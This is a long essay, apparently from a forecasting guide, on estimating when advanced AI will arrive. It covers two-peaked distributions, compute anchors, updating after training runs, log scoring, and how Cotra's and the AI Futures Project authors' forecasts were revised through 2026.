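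### Whether AI needs a new idea

A forecaster might also expect two peaks when unsure whether present methods are enough. AI risk researchers Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski debated this in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). Benson-Tilsen thinks that a powerful mind depends on many algorithmic ideas, that evolution found them through an enormous search, and that people have found only a few. Demski put the chance of rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029 at about 50 percent.

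Demski first argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at around the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would be no coincidence, because AI systems learn mostly from data that people produce, and Demski accepted that this defeated the argument as stated. Demski's better argument is that developers have changed methods whenever one was nearing its limit. Training on text limits a model to what people can write. Training on people's ratings, which produced ChatGPT in 2022, raises the limit to what people can recognize as good. Training on problems with checkable answers, which produced o1 in 2024, raises the limit further.

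An audience member at a live version of the debate compared this to whack-a-mole, in which Demski could answer each known weakness of AI but not the ones nobody had noticed. Demski replied that researchers can fail as many times as they like and try again. They also don't have to fix every weakness themselves, because AI that is good enough at AI research could take over the work.

Some of the evidence now favors Demski. In 2025 Demski and Benson-Tilsen agreed that language models did poorly on novel problems, and Demski complained that their proofs of new theorems usually contained a hidden basic error. 80,000 Hours reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important mathematical problems, many of them decades old. Benson-Tilsen's other main complaint, that models need far more data than people do, is harder to dismiss. Demski pointed to a research contest in which small models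 reached the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about as much text as a person learns from. That shows the gap can shrink, but GPT-2 could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs.

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), Benson-Tilsen accepts that rapid growth in inputs raises the yearly chance of AGI, but only if all the necessary inputs are growing. Original thinking about intelligence may not be growing, because many new researchers work on variations of the same ideas, and adding people can hardly speed up a series of insights that each depend on the last.

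Neither Benson-Tilsen nor Kokotajlo has a forecast with two peaks. In 2023 Benson-Tilsen gave AGI a 3 to 10 percent chance of arriving in the first 10 to 15 years and a 40 to 45 percent chance in the 45 years after that, with a median of about 2075. That is roughly 0.2 to 1 percent a year at first, then about 1 percent a year for decades. Two peaks would make more sense for someone who can't decide between the two views. Demski admits to being undecided, with a median that is decades away after talking with Benson-Tilsen and only years away after talking with Kokotajlo.

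Even then, the later possibility may not form a peak. Benson-Tilsen suggests modeling it with Erlang distributions, which describe the waiting time for a given number of random events that happen one after another. If k ideas are missing and each takes m years on average, the most likely date is

(k − 1) × m years from now

With one idea missing, the most likely date is now, because the idea is as likely to turn up this year as in any later year and it can only turn up once. 80,000 Hours puts fundamental advances such as deep learning at about one a decade. With m at 10, and assuming that new ideas really are necessary, the chance of arrival per year is:

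| Ideas missing | Now | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 3.7% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Three | 0% | 1.8% | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| One to five, all equally likely | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 1.6% |

Suppose the forecaster gives this case a 50 percent chance and otherwise expects arrival in about three years, give or take a year and a half. If exactly three ideas are missing, the combined curve falls to 0.8 percent a year in year 8 and rises again to 1.4 percent in year 20. If the number could be anything from one to five, the curve levels off at about 1 percent and then declines. Needing a breakthrough that nobody can date is therefore a reason for a thick tail, but a second peak requires some confidence that several breakthroughs are missing and a rough idea of how many.

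### Work that is hard to check

Training by trial and error works best when a computer can mark the answers, which may leave AI weak at tasks where it can't. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They had AI agents write research papers, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

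METR tested both kinds of work for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities kept improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

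Todd regards this as the strongest case against rapid progress. If coding is half of an engineer's job and AI makes it ten times faster, the engineer's output only about doubles. Once AI has automated the checkable work, its revenue stops growing, investors lose interest and progress slows. That slowdown would produce the low stretch between the peaks. In the later peak, advanced AI would arrive only after AI had learned judgment, perhaps from years of experience in real workplaces.

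Todd is unconvinced by the case, arguing in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (2026) that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, though it may be improving more slowly than average at research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing. The search for more efficient ways of learning may be easy to check, in which case AI could help to close the gap in as little as a year.

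The disagreement matters for the shape of the forecast because a growing delay leaves more room for a second peak than a fixed one. As an invented example, suppose checkable skills need eight more doublings and open-ended skills need fourteen. If both double every four months, they arrive in 2.7 and 4.7 years. That two-year gap produces separate peaks only if the forecaster can date both arrivals to within about a year. If open-ended skills instead double every eight months, they take 9.3 years, and the wider gap leaves room for a second peak.

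A forecast with two peaks also requires real doubt about whether advanced AI needs the open-ended skills. If it certainly does, only the later date is relevant. If checkable skills are enough to automate AI research, as Demski suspects, the earlier date may be right, and the open-ended skills will follow quickly.

This reason for a late component is the easiest to turn into a peak because researchers can measure the rate of improvement, but they haven't yet measured it precisely. If a forecaster knows only that the doubling time for open-ended skills is between 4 and 24 months, the late arrival could come anywhere from 4.7 to 28 years from now, a range so wide that the late component is again a tail instead of a peak.

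### Anchors with a gap between them

Two estimates of the compute requirement can be so far apart that effective compute takes years to grow from one to the other. For example, two equally likely hypotheses might have centers seven orders of magnitude apart, each with a spread of two orders. The compute distribution then has a height of 10 percent per order of magnitude at each center and 4.3 percent halfway between. If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, the arrival forecast has two equally high peaks seven years apart. If growth slows to a quarter of that rate at the halfway point, the second peak comes 17.5 years after the first and reaches only 2.5 percent a year.

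The arithmetic is sound, but the gap between the peaks is suspicious because an anchor is only a quantity somebody thought to calculate. The lack of a calculation that gives 10^35 FLOP isn't evidence that 10^35 FLOP wouldn't be enough. In Cotra's mixture, the middle anchors fill the gap between the lifetime and evolution anchors. A forecaster who removes those middle anchors needs a reason to think those amounts of compute wouldn't be enough, such as a belief that neural networks will stall and that only a rerun of evolution is certain to succeed.

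Even then, the upper anchor is a poor guide to when advanced AI will arrive. Benson-Tilsen expects that the first people to simulate evolution on a huge scale would see basically nothing happen, and that making it work would take new concepts, much engineering and many sequential steps. AI could therefore arrive many years after the compute is available, which flattens the second peak further.

### The shapes of published forecasts

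The forecasts Ord collected for Forethought support a single peak. Kokotajlo's curve for top-expert AI, the example from the start, has its only peak in 2028 and a tail that runs past 2050. The 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil of when remote work will be automated have the same shape, stretched by different amounts, and so does the community forecast on the prediction site Metaculus. Ord's own forecast has an 80 percent interval of 3 to 100 years.

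Ord suggests that averaging the three 2023 forecasts would be reasonable. That wouldn't necessarily produce a second peak either, because stretched curves overlap so much. For example, the average of two log-normal curves for the waiting time has only one peak if their medians are 4 and 40 years and each is uncertain by a factor of 2.7 in either direction.

More recent forecasts are just as lopsided. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), an August forecast for the Automated Coder, the three forecasters gave these dates:

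| Forecaster | 10 percent by | 50 percent by | 90 percent by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's curve gives an average probability of about 15 percent a year between the first two dates and 1 percent a year between the last two. All three have since moved towards earlier dates, but the August figures show that a forecast can have a long tail even when its median is only a few years away.

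### What forms and smoothing hide

Published forecasts may lack second peaks partly because of how people collect and draw the forecasts. For example, Lifland's three dates would fit both a tail that declines steadily from 2030 and a lump of probability around 2060.

A form that asks only for the dates by which a forecaster sees a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of arrival, then fits a single-peaked curve to them, will miss a second peak. The earlier forecaster who gave equal weight to 2031, give or take 1.5 years, and 2051, give or take 6, would answer late 2029, 2035 and 2056. A skewed log-normal curve through those dates peaks in about 2030 and gives a 20 percent chance of arrival from 2037 to 2045. The forecaster's own figure for that period is 7 percent.

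Smoothing does similar damage. If two equally likely groups of dates are ten years apart and each has a standard deviation of three years, there are two peaks. Smoothing the curve with a bell-shaped window whose standard deviation is four years widens each group to

√(3² + 4²) = 5 years

The groups are then exactly two standard deviations apart, and the dip disappears. Cumulative curves, which Epoch AI used for a 2023 collection of forecasts, also hide a second peak, because it appears only as a slight steepening.

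A graph can also show a peak that isn't in the forecast. When Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast into presidential terms, the last bar (24 percent) is taller than the one before it (13 percent) only because it covers all the remaining years.

The tools probably don't explain the whole pattern. The August forecasts came from a simulation that can produce a forecast of any shape. According to 80,000 Hours, the AI Futures Project expects growth in computing power to slow gradually, and a gradual slowdown tends to produce one peak. Still, anyone who suspects a second peak should ask forecasters for the chance of arrival in each five-year period, or for a separate forecast under each hypothesis, before fitting a curve.

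### A test for a second peak

A forecaster should draw a second peak only after naming its cause, giving it a date and saying what observation would remove it.

A pause in development is a clear reason to give a forecast a second peak. Suppose the leading developers agree to stop training larger models in 2028 and to start again in 2033. The chance of arrival would be close to zero for those five years and then jump when the agreement expired, especially if chips and ideas had piled up in the meantime. If the agreement collapsed early, the 2033 peak would disappear. Forecasts that assume development goes as fast as possible can't show this second peak.

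A war over Taiwan is a weaker case for two peaks. Todd thinks an invasion would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories and halt the supply of AI chips, and that new factories elsewhere might restore some of the supply within a couple of years. In February 2025, Metaculus put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at 25 percent. Because the interruption may never happen and its starting date is unknown, it would lower the curve a little over many years instead of splitting it into two peaks.

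A slowdown in the growth of computing power justifies a second peak only if the forecaster expects it to be abrupt and thinks advanced AI will probably need more computing power than is available when the slowdown begins. The second peak then belongs in the years when computing power, growing more slowly, reaches the middle of the forecaster's probability distribution for the amount needed. The forecaster should drop the second peak if chip sales are still growing at 2.5x a year in 2031.

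A forecaster who argues that AI needs a new idea can't date the late peak without defending an estimate of how many ideas are missing. The gap between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended work could support a date once researchers have measured how fast each is improving. If METR's staff start using tests that AI has designed, or reviewers start accepting papers like the ones they rejected for Kapoor and colleagues, the forecaster should move probability from the late peak to the early one.

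## Checking the distribution and revising it

Advanced AI will arrive only once, so nobody can check a forecast of its arrival the way we check a weather forecaster, over hundreds of days. But we can test some of the forecast before then. Every larger training run that fails to produce advanced AI rules out some possible computing requirements, and forecasts of chip prices, spending and task lengths can be checked within a few years.

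### Removing levels already reached

If effective compute reaches some level and the system hasn't arrived, the forecaster deletes the probability at or below that level and scales up the rest to total 100 percent:

new density = old density / chance that the requirement was above the level reached

Take the earlier log-uniform distribution from 10^26 to 10^38 FLOP, which gives each of its twelve orders of magnitude 8.3 percent.

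| Level reached without arrival | Orders left | Chance that the next order is enough | Median requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 8.3% | 10^32 |
| 10^29 | 9 | 11.1% | 10^33.5 |
| 10^32 | 6 | 16.7% | 10^35 |
| 10^35 | 3 | 33.3% | 10^36.5 |

Each failure raises both the chance that the next order of magnitude will be enough and the median, because the full 100 percent is now spread over fewer orders of magnitude, all of them higher. Under Davidson's rule for counting failed attempts, which has no upper limit, the chance falls instead, so two forecasters who agree today can revise that chance in opposite directions after the same failed run. If the last row seems implausible, that is a reason to doubt the limit of 10^38.

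In a mixture, the weights also change when advanced AI has not arrived by a given date. In the two-view example, suppose 2034 begins without advanced AI. The probability of this was only 2.3 percent under the early view and 99.8 percent under the late view, so the early view's weight falls from 50 percent to about 2 percent.

The level reached is uncertain. Grok 4's training run is equivalent to either 1.2 × 10^29 or 5 × 10^31 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, depending on which of the earlier rates of algorithmic progress is right. The lower figure removes 26 percent of the log-uniform distribution, and the higher removes 48 percent.

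A training run of a given size also does not fully test whether that much compute is enough, because the developer may have used the wrong methods. A forecaster who thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the run was a fair test should keep 30 percent of the probability below the run's level. With the lower figure for Grok 4, this leaves a 9 percent chance that present training runs are already large enough and only the right methods are missing. Each order of magnitude above that level then gets 10.2 percent instead of 11.2.

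The unadjusted lifetime anchor, 10^24 FLOP, has fared worst. PaLM passed it in 2022, and Epoch AI lists Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model to pass 10^26. Suppose a forecaster gave this anchor a weight of 25 percent and a spread of two orders of magnitude. Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 physical FLOP, and only 9 percent of the anchor's distribution lies above that. If the other hypotheses lose none of their distributions, the anchor's weight falls to 3 percent. If the forecaster also counts algorithmic progress at 3x a year, it falls below 0.2 percent. The training runs have refuted the idea that AI systems of the 2020s learn as efficiently as children do, but they don't rule out a future algorithm that does.

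### When people dispute the threshold

Deleting the probability below the present level of computing power makes sense only if the system hasn't arrived, and people no longer agree about that. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) lists ten years, five years and "negative two months" among the short timelines that people hold. Someone who thinks the system arrived two months ago has to delete the probability above the present level instead.

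Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warns that when powerful AI seems only a few years away, changing its definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of the time remaining. She defines three thresholds for a field such as AI research. AI reaches "adequacy" when it can make any progress at all without people, "parity" when losing the AI would slow the field more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed the work up. In April 2026 she thought AI research hadn't reached adequacy, but she wouldn't have been totally shocked to learn that it had. Companies are unlikely to test this directly, because they would have to stop all their researchers from working.

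A forecaster who is unsure whether AI has already passed the threshold can assign that possibility a probability. If it is 10 percent, 10 percent of the compute distribution should stay at or below the present level and the other 90 percent should go above it. The forecaster should also write down the test for advanced AI before seeing the next system. A forecaster who tightens the definition whenever a system comes close to meeting it will conclude at every check that advanced AI has not arrived, and no evidence could show that the forecast was too late.

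### Scoring a forecast

The usual way to grade a probability distribution is the logarithmic score:

score = ln(density the forecast gave to what happened)

The logarithmic score is the natural log of the probability, or probability density, that a forecast gave to what actually happened. Higher scores are better, and doubling the density adds 0.69. Forecasters expect the best score when they report what they believe. For example, someone who believes an event has a 70 percent chance expects a score of −0.61 from reporting 70 percent and −0.76 from reporting 90 percent.

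The table applies the score to the three ways of combining the two views, which are centered on 2031 and 2051. It gives each forecast's density at the start of the year, in percent per year.

| Arrival | Average the probabilities | Average the quantiles | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 10.7 | 0.6 | 19.3 |
| 2041 | 0.8 | 10.6 | 0.002 |
| 2051 | 3.3 | 0.3 | Almost none |

If advanced AI arrives in 2032, averaging probabilities does better than averaging quantiles by a factor of about 18, or 2.9 points. If it arrives in 2041, averaging quantiles does better by a factor of about 13, or 2.6 points. The geometric average does best for arrival in 2032, but for 2041 it does worse than averaging probabilities by a factor of about 400. One result can't show which rule is better in general, though it can be strong evidence about which forecast was better.

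A forecaster can't get a good score just by being vague. If the true errors follow a bell curve with spread σ and the forecaster states a spread of s, the average loss compared with stating σ is

ln(s/σ) + σ²/(2s²) − 1/2

| Stated spread, when the true spread is 2 orders | Average loss | Density lower by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 orders | 6.1 | 450 |
| 1 order | 0.81 | 2.2 |
| 4 orders | 0.32 | 1.4 |
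| 8 orders | 0.92 | 2.5 |

A distribution that is too narrow soon harms a forecast far more than one that is too wide. A forecaster who can't tell whether the spread should be two orders of magnitude or four should therefore lean towards four.

Years without an arrival also count toward a forecaster's score. A forecaster who gave a 5 percent chance of arrival by now loses 0.05 points, and one who gave 50 percent loses 0.69.

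### The record of the 2020 report

Cotra's report gave a 10 percent chance by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. These are the chances that somebody could afford the necessary training run, so the dates should be somewhat earlier than those for advanced AI itself. The absence of advanced AI so far has barely lowered the forecast's score, because the report gave very little probability to the years up to 2026. The forecast will score poorly if advanced AI arrives in the next few years. But people can already check the growth rates and other inputs used to calculate the dates, and the main error was that the report assumed too low a rate of algorithmic progress.

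In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest held from June to October 2022, 80 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in earlier contests) and 89 experts answered questions that covered several of those inputs. In a comparison written up with the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model. The superforecasters expected computation to cost more than Cotra did and developers to spend less on it, but they expected algorithms to improve faster. With their inputs, the model gave a 35 percent chance of advanced AI by 2070 and 60 percent by 2100, whereas Cotra's own inputs gave about 46 percent by 2050.

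By 2023, Epoch AI's estimates of chip performance per dollar and of the largest training run's cost were already above the tournament's forecasts for the end of 2024. The superforecasters did worse than Cotra on these inputs, even though they made their predictions two years later and for an earlier date. They were closer than Cotra on algorithms, but the tournament's question was about image classifiers, so it is only limited evidence that they foresaw progress in language models.

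The forecasters' overall views were more conservative than the model's output. In the main tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.75 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year by 2100, while the median expert gave 19 percent. Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but skill at forecasting elections and wars evidently didn't carry over to forecasting the price of computing.

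### Cotra against Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky attacked the 2020 report for forecasting dates that were too late, and the mood of 2026 suggests he was right. How right he was is harder to judge, because he never published a distribution. In 2021 he wrote that his behavior seemed to reveal a median well before 2050. A year later he wrote that a child conceived then might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten. People have inferred a median of around 2029 from remarks like these, but nobody can score an inferred median fairly.

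One of Cotra's defenders estimated how much her forecast differed from those of the people who expected AGI soonest. Cotra gave about a 15 percent chance of AGI before 2036, with perhaps 10 percent falling from 2025 on. The others might have given that later period 40 percent. If AGI arrives by 2036, they will have given that outcome four times the probability she did, and if it doesn't, she will have given that outcome 1.5 times the probability they did (0.9/0.6). Either difference is real, but much smaller than a comparison of 2050 with 2029 suggests.

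Comparing medians exaggerates the disagreement because a modest shift of probability can move the median by decades when the tail is long. The forecasts of Kokotajlo and Erdil, who debated each other in November 2026, are an example. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, and Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Yet Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50 percent, that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. They agreed that this difference wasn't huge and that a serious plan was needed at either probability.

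Cotra's account of how AI would progress has held up better than Yudkowsky's. He expected a new kind of method to make her calculation irrelevant, and Astral Codex Ten finds that no such shift had occurred by 2026. It does credit him with a sound argument that if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something quicker first. Deep learning turned out to be the quick route. It seems fair to say that Yudkowsky was closer on the date, but that Cotra took the greater risk by publishing numbers other people could check.

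### Cotra's revisions

Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022. By 2025 she was forecasting a weaker milestone, and gave it a 25 percent chance of arriving by about 2028 and a 50 percent chance by 2031 or 2032.

We can check whether such moves fit the width of the first forecast. If a coherent forecaster gives an event probability p, the chance that this probability ever rises to q is at most p/q. This is because the event should happen in a fraction q of the cases where the probability rises that far, and its total probability is only p. Cotra's report gave about 10 percent by 2031, and she later gave about 50 percent. If both figures were for the same milestone, the chance of such a rise would be at most one in five. The later figure is for a weaker milestone, which loosens that limit, so the rise counts only mildly against the first forecast. It's also a little suspicious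 that the moves all went the same way, since a good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision.

A short-range forecast of hers failed more clearly. In January 2026 she predicted the length of software task that the best AI would complete half the time by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of less than 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published that March, she reported that a new model was already at about 12 hours and said she now expected over 100 by December. A log-normal curve fitted to her median and upper figure gives more than 100 hours a chance of about 1 percent. (The new measurement was very noisy, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 66 hours.)

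Her largest revision came in November. METR had investigated Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, and found that its models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as in the year before. METR attributed most of the continuing acceleration to AI's help with research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help that implies:

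1. Capability grows through training compute and through better algorithms. If only algorithms speed up, they have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast to double the total.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speedup today may have to be around 10 times.

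Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speedup of about 12 times. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but did not work on the investigation. METR redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the investigation on trust.

### The AI Futures authors' revisions

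*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a fast route to superintelligence that ran through 2027, the authors' most likely year but not their median. They have since revised their dates in both directions. Lifland's median for AI that matches top experts moved from 2032 to 2031 in April 2025. It moved to 2033 in July, after he and his colleagues corrected their model and saw evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. In November it moved to 2035, when a new model gave later dates.

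In 2026 the dates came forward again. The medians below are for the Automated Coder.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the main reasons for the April revision. The length of tasks AI could handle was doubling faster than the authors had assumed. Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder after seeing what the latest model could do. He had thought it would need to succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person three years, and he reduced that to one year.

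Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded their own scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measured progress ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later data raised this to about 75 percent. The result depends on the method of averaging. The authors preferred averaging across categories of prediction, which gave 58 to 66 percent, while the median individual prediction was at 84 percent.

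By August they had three methods for dating the Automated Coder. They extrapolated task length, AI companies' revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers. All three gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. The third method starts from his estimates of a twofold speedup in August and a twentyfold one at the milestone, and he guessed that the excess over 1 doubled every five months. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19:

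log₂(19) = 4.2 doublings × 5 months = 21 months, or May 2028

Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast three months later, after METR's report. They calculated that AI progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4 percent. They now expect an AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary to arrive in 2027.

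### Did the moves fit the widths?

The dates moved less than they seem to have. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave an 80 percent interval for each forecaster. Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and a straight line between his 10 percent and 50 percent dates implies about an 18 percent chance that the Automated Coder arrives by the end of 2027. By November he gave a harder milestone more than a 50 percent chance by the same date. Under the p/q rule, a coherent forecaster has at most a 36 percent chance of such a rise. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's August update, Kokotajlo then gave a 23 percent chance of top-expert AI by the end of 2027. The authors' November range is 35 to 65 percent. Even if Kokotajlo's estimate is at the top of that range, the rule allows up to a 35 percent chance of a rise that large.

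The wide distributions over dates held up, but the model underneath them did badly, having assigned less than 4 percent to something the authors now believe. The adjustments for unknown errors also went in only one direction. The AI Futures Project explains that Lifland moved his median later than the model's output to allow for undiscovered mistakes, and Halstead lowered the probability of arrival by January 2030 from the model's 70 percent to 60 percent. Both expected unknown problems to cause delay, but the surprise pointed towards earlier arrival.

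The November forecast relies partly on the conditioning step described above, in which the authors kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. This gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Keeping so few simulations makes the result depend on the extremes of the model's inputs, which the authors had least reason to examine carefully.

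There are also good reasons to doubt the size of the speedup. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR did not rule out a large contribution from computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers became more productive should give them more computing power. Tadepalli also calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers, they typically said they would give up 40 percent of headcount, or 30 percent of their team's compute, to keep the models, which implies a speedup of only about 1.3.

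If we treat the different speedups as comparable, Kokotajlo's simple method gives very different dates depending on the starting speedup. Counting from November 2026, the Automated Coder is four months away (early 2027) with a speedup of 12 and 30 months away (the middle of 2029) with a speedup of 1.3. Surveys of people's own productivity are weak evidence for choosing between these dates.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a middle position and gives the superhuman researcher a somewhat less than 50 percent chance of arriving in 2027. He thinks many people revised their forecasts so sharply in November because they had failed to do so months earlier, when the companies were already describing the acceleration. That seems right for forecasters who had ignored the companies' claims, but those who had given the claims some credence should have revised less after reading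 METR's report.

### What the AI of late 2026 implies

If physical compute and algorithms have kept growing at 5x and 3x a year, the largest training run a year after Grok 4's is equivalent to about 2 × 10^30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Removing all probability below that level from the simplified version of Cotra's mixture raises its median requirement from about 10^35 to 10^36.5 FLOP. It also cuts the weight of the short-horizon anchor from 20 to 14 percent and makes the evolution anchor look more relevant. The arithmetic is correct, but the forecast is bad because it uses only the fact that advanced AI hasn't arrived and ignores what AI can now do.

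In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Developers therefore already have enough compute for this kind of mathematics when an expert guides the work.

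Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, from the same month, tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

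The two results are compatible, since a computer could check the proof and nobody can check a research report that way. They show that two milestones forecasters used to treat as one have different compute requirements. Solving famous problems with a formal answer takes no more than the present level of compute, while replacing a competent research analyst takes more, or at least methods that make better use of the present level.

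The proof should also move weight away from the long-horizon and evolution anchors. Developers almost certainly didn't train Claude on thousands of examples that each lasted years, so skills learned on shorter problems must have carried over. In March Cotra suggested that AI that can handle 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, because a project that takes a team years usually breaks down into tasks of a few weeks. She thought this probably wouldn't work completely, because dividing up a six-month project well might take two months. Epoch's results support her caution, since choosing what matters is the part the models did badly.

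Crox's method gives a rough estimate of how far AI is from full automation. On Davidson's curve, AI that can do 2.5 percent of cognitive tasks is 5.3 orders of magnitude short, and AI that can do 20 percent is 4 orders short. Someone impressed by the proof might choose 20 percent, and someone impressed by Epoch's test might choose 2.5 percent. At 15x growth a year, full automation is 3.4 years away if the share is 20 percent and 4.5 years away if it is 2.5 percent, a difference of only about a year.

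These figures depend on a curve that Davidson drew before any of this happened, so they should have a spread of at least a couple of orders of magnitude. Still, measuring the requirement from today's largest run lets forecasters agree on how far AI has to go even if they disagree about whether algorithms have improved 3x or 10x a year. If they measured it in 2020 FLOP instead, that disagreement would give them very different totals.

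## Whether to report a median date

Most people who ask for a forecast want a year, and forecasters usually give them the median, which is the best single date for some purposes. But when the distribution is wide, small changes in opinion can move the median by a decade, and some forecasters refuse to name a year at all.

### What a median is good for

The median has the smallest expected error, measured as the number of years between the named date and the actual one. Suppose a forecaster considers naming a date one year later. That adds a year of error if the system arrives before the named date and removes a year if it arrives afterwards. With F(t) for the chance of arrival by the named date:

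change in expected error = F(t) − (1 − F(t)) = 2F(t) − 1

While F(t) is below 50 percent, a later date reduces the expected error. Once F(t) is above 50 percent, a later date increases it.

The mean, or ordinary average, is much less suitable than the median. A forecast that gives any probability to "never" has no mean date, but it has a median as long as the chance of arrival is at least 50 percent. The mean also depends on parts of the tail that nobody knows much about. In August 2026 Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070. Moving the average date of that last tenth from 2100 to 2300 would delay the mean by 20 years without changing the median.

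Medians also make it easy to follow how someone's forecast changes over time. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) traces its authors' medians for AGI because they had recorded that number more often than any other. In 2018 Kokotajlo's median was about 2070. It was 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. The 2070 figure is partly a reconstruction, since in 2018 he had given a 30 percent chance of AGI by 2040 rather than a median.

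Subtracting one median from another is less safe. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, Lifland gave medians of about 2032 for the Automated Coder and 2035 for AI that beats top experts, but his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years. Such mismatches appear when waiting times have long tails. For example, suppose two steps happen in sequence, and each, once started, has the same chance of finishing in any year until it does, with an average wait of ten years. The median wait is 6.9 years for one step and 16.8 years for both. Subtracting gives 9.9 years for the second step, but its actual median is 6.9.

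### When a small change moves it ten years

In the earlier example, the forecaster gave equal weight to a view centered on 2031 and another centered on 2051. The median is 2035 because almost all of the early view's probability falls before that year and almost all of the late view's falls after it. But advanced AI has only about a 0.5 percent chance of arriving in 2035 itself.

If the weight on the early view falls from 55 to 45 percent, the median moves from 2033 to 2043. The chance of arrival by the start of 2037 falls only from 55 to 46 percent. Near equal weights, the median is more sensitive still, and cutting the early view from 50 to 49 percent moves it from 2035 to 2038. Nobody can judge the weights that finely. For small changes:

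shift in the median ≈ probability moved across it / height of the curve there

The curve is very low between the peaks, so a little probability moves the median a long way.

The median is also only slightly better than other dates in this example. Its expected error is 10.0 years, compared with 10.6 for 2031 and 10.1 for 2041.

Single-peaked forecasts with long tails, such as Lifland's from August, have a milder form of the same problem. If a forecast puts a 1 percent probability on each year just after the median, moving five percentage points from before the median to the far end of the tail delays the median by five years.

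### Does more uncertainty mean a later date?

People often assume that forecasters who admit more doubt should give later dates. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky has a character called Humbali argue this. Yudkowsky expects AGI sooner than Open Philanthropy does, so he puts more probability on each of the coming years. Humbali concludes that Yudkowsky is the more confident of the two and, to the extent he might be wrong, should move towards Open Philanthropy's median of 2050.

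Yudkowsky replies with a forecast that is even more spread out. Humans have gone at least 50,000 years without building AGI, so someone who knew nothing else might guess that it will take about another 50,000. This forecast is extremely humble by Humbali's measure, but it implies a roughly 99 percent chance that AGI won't arrive in the next 1,000 years, and Humbali admits that claiming this would be overconfident.

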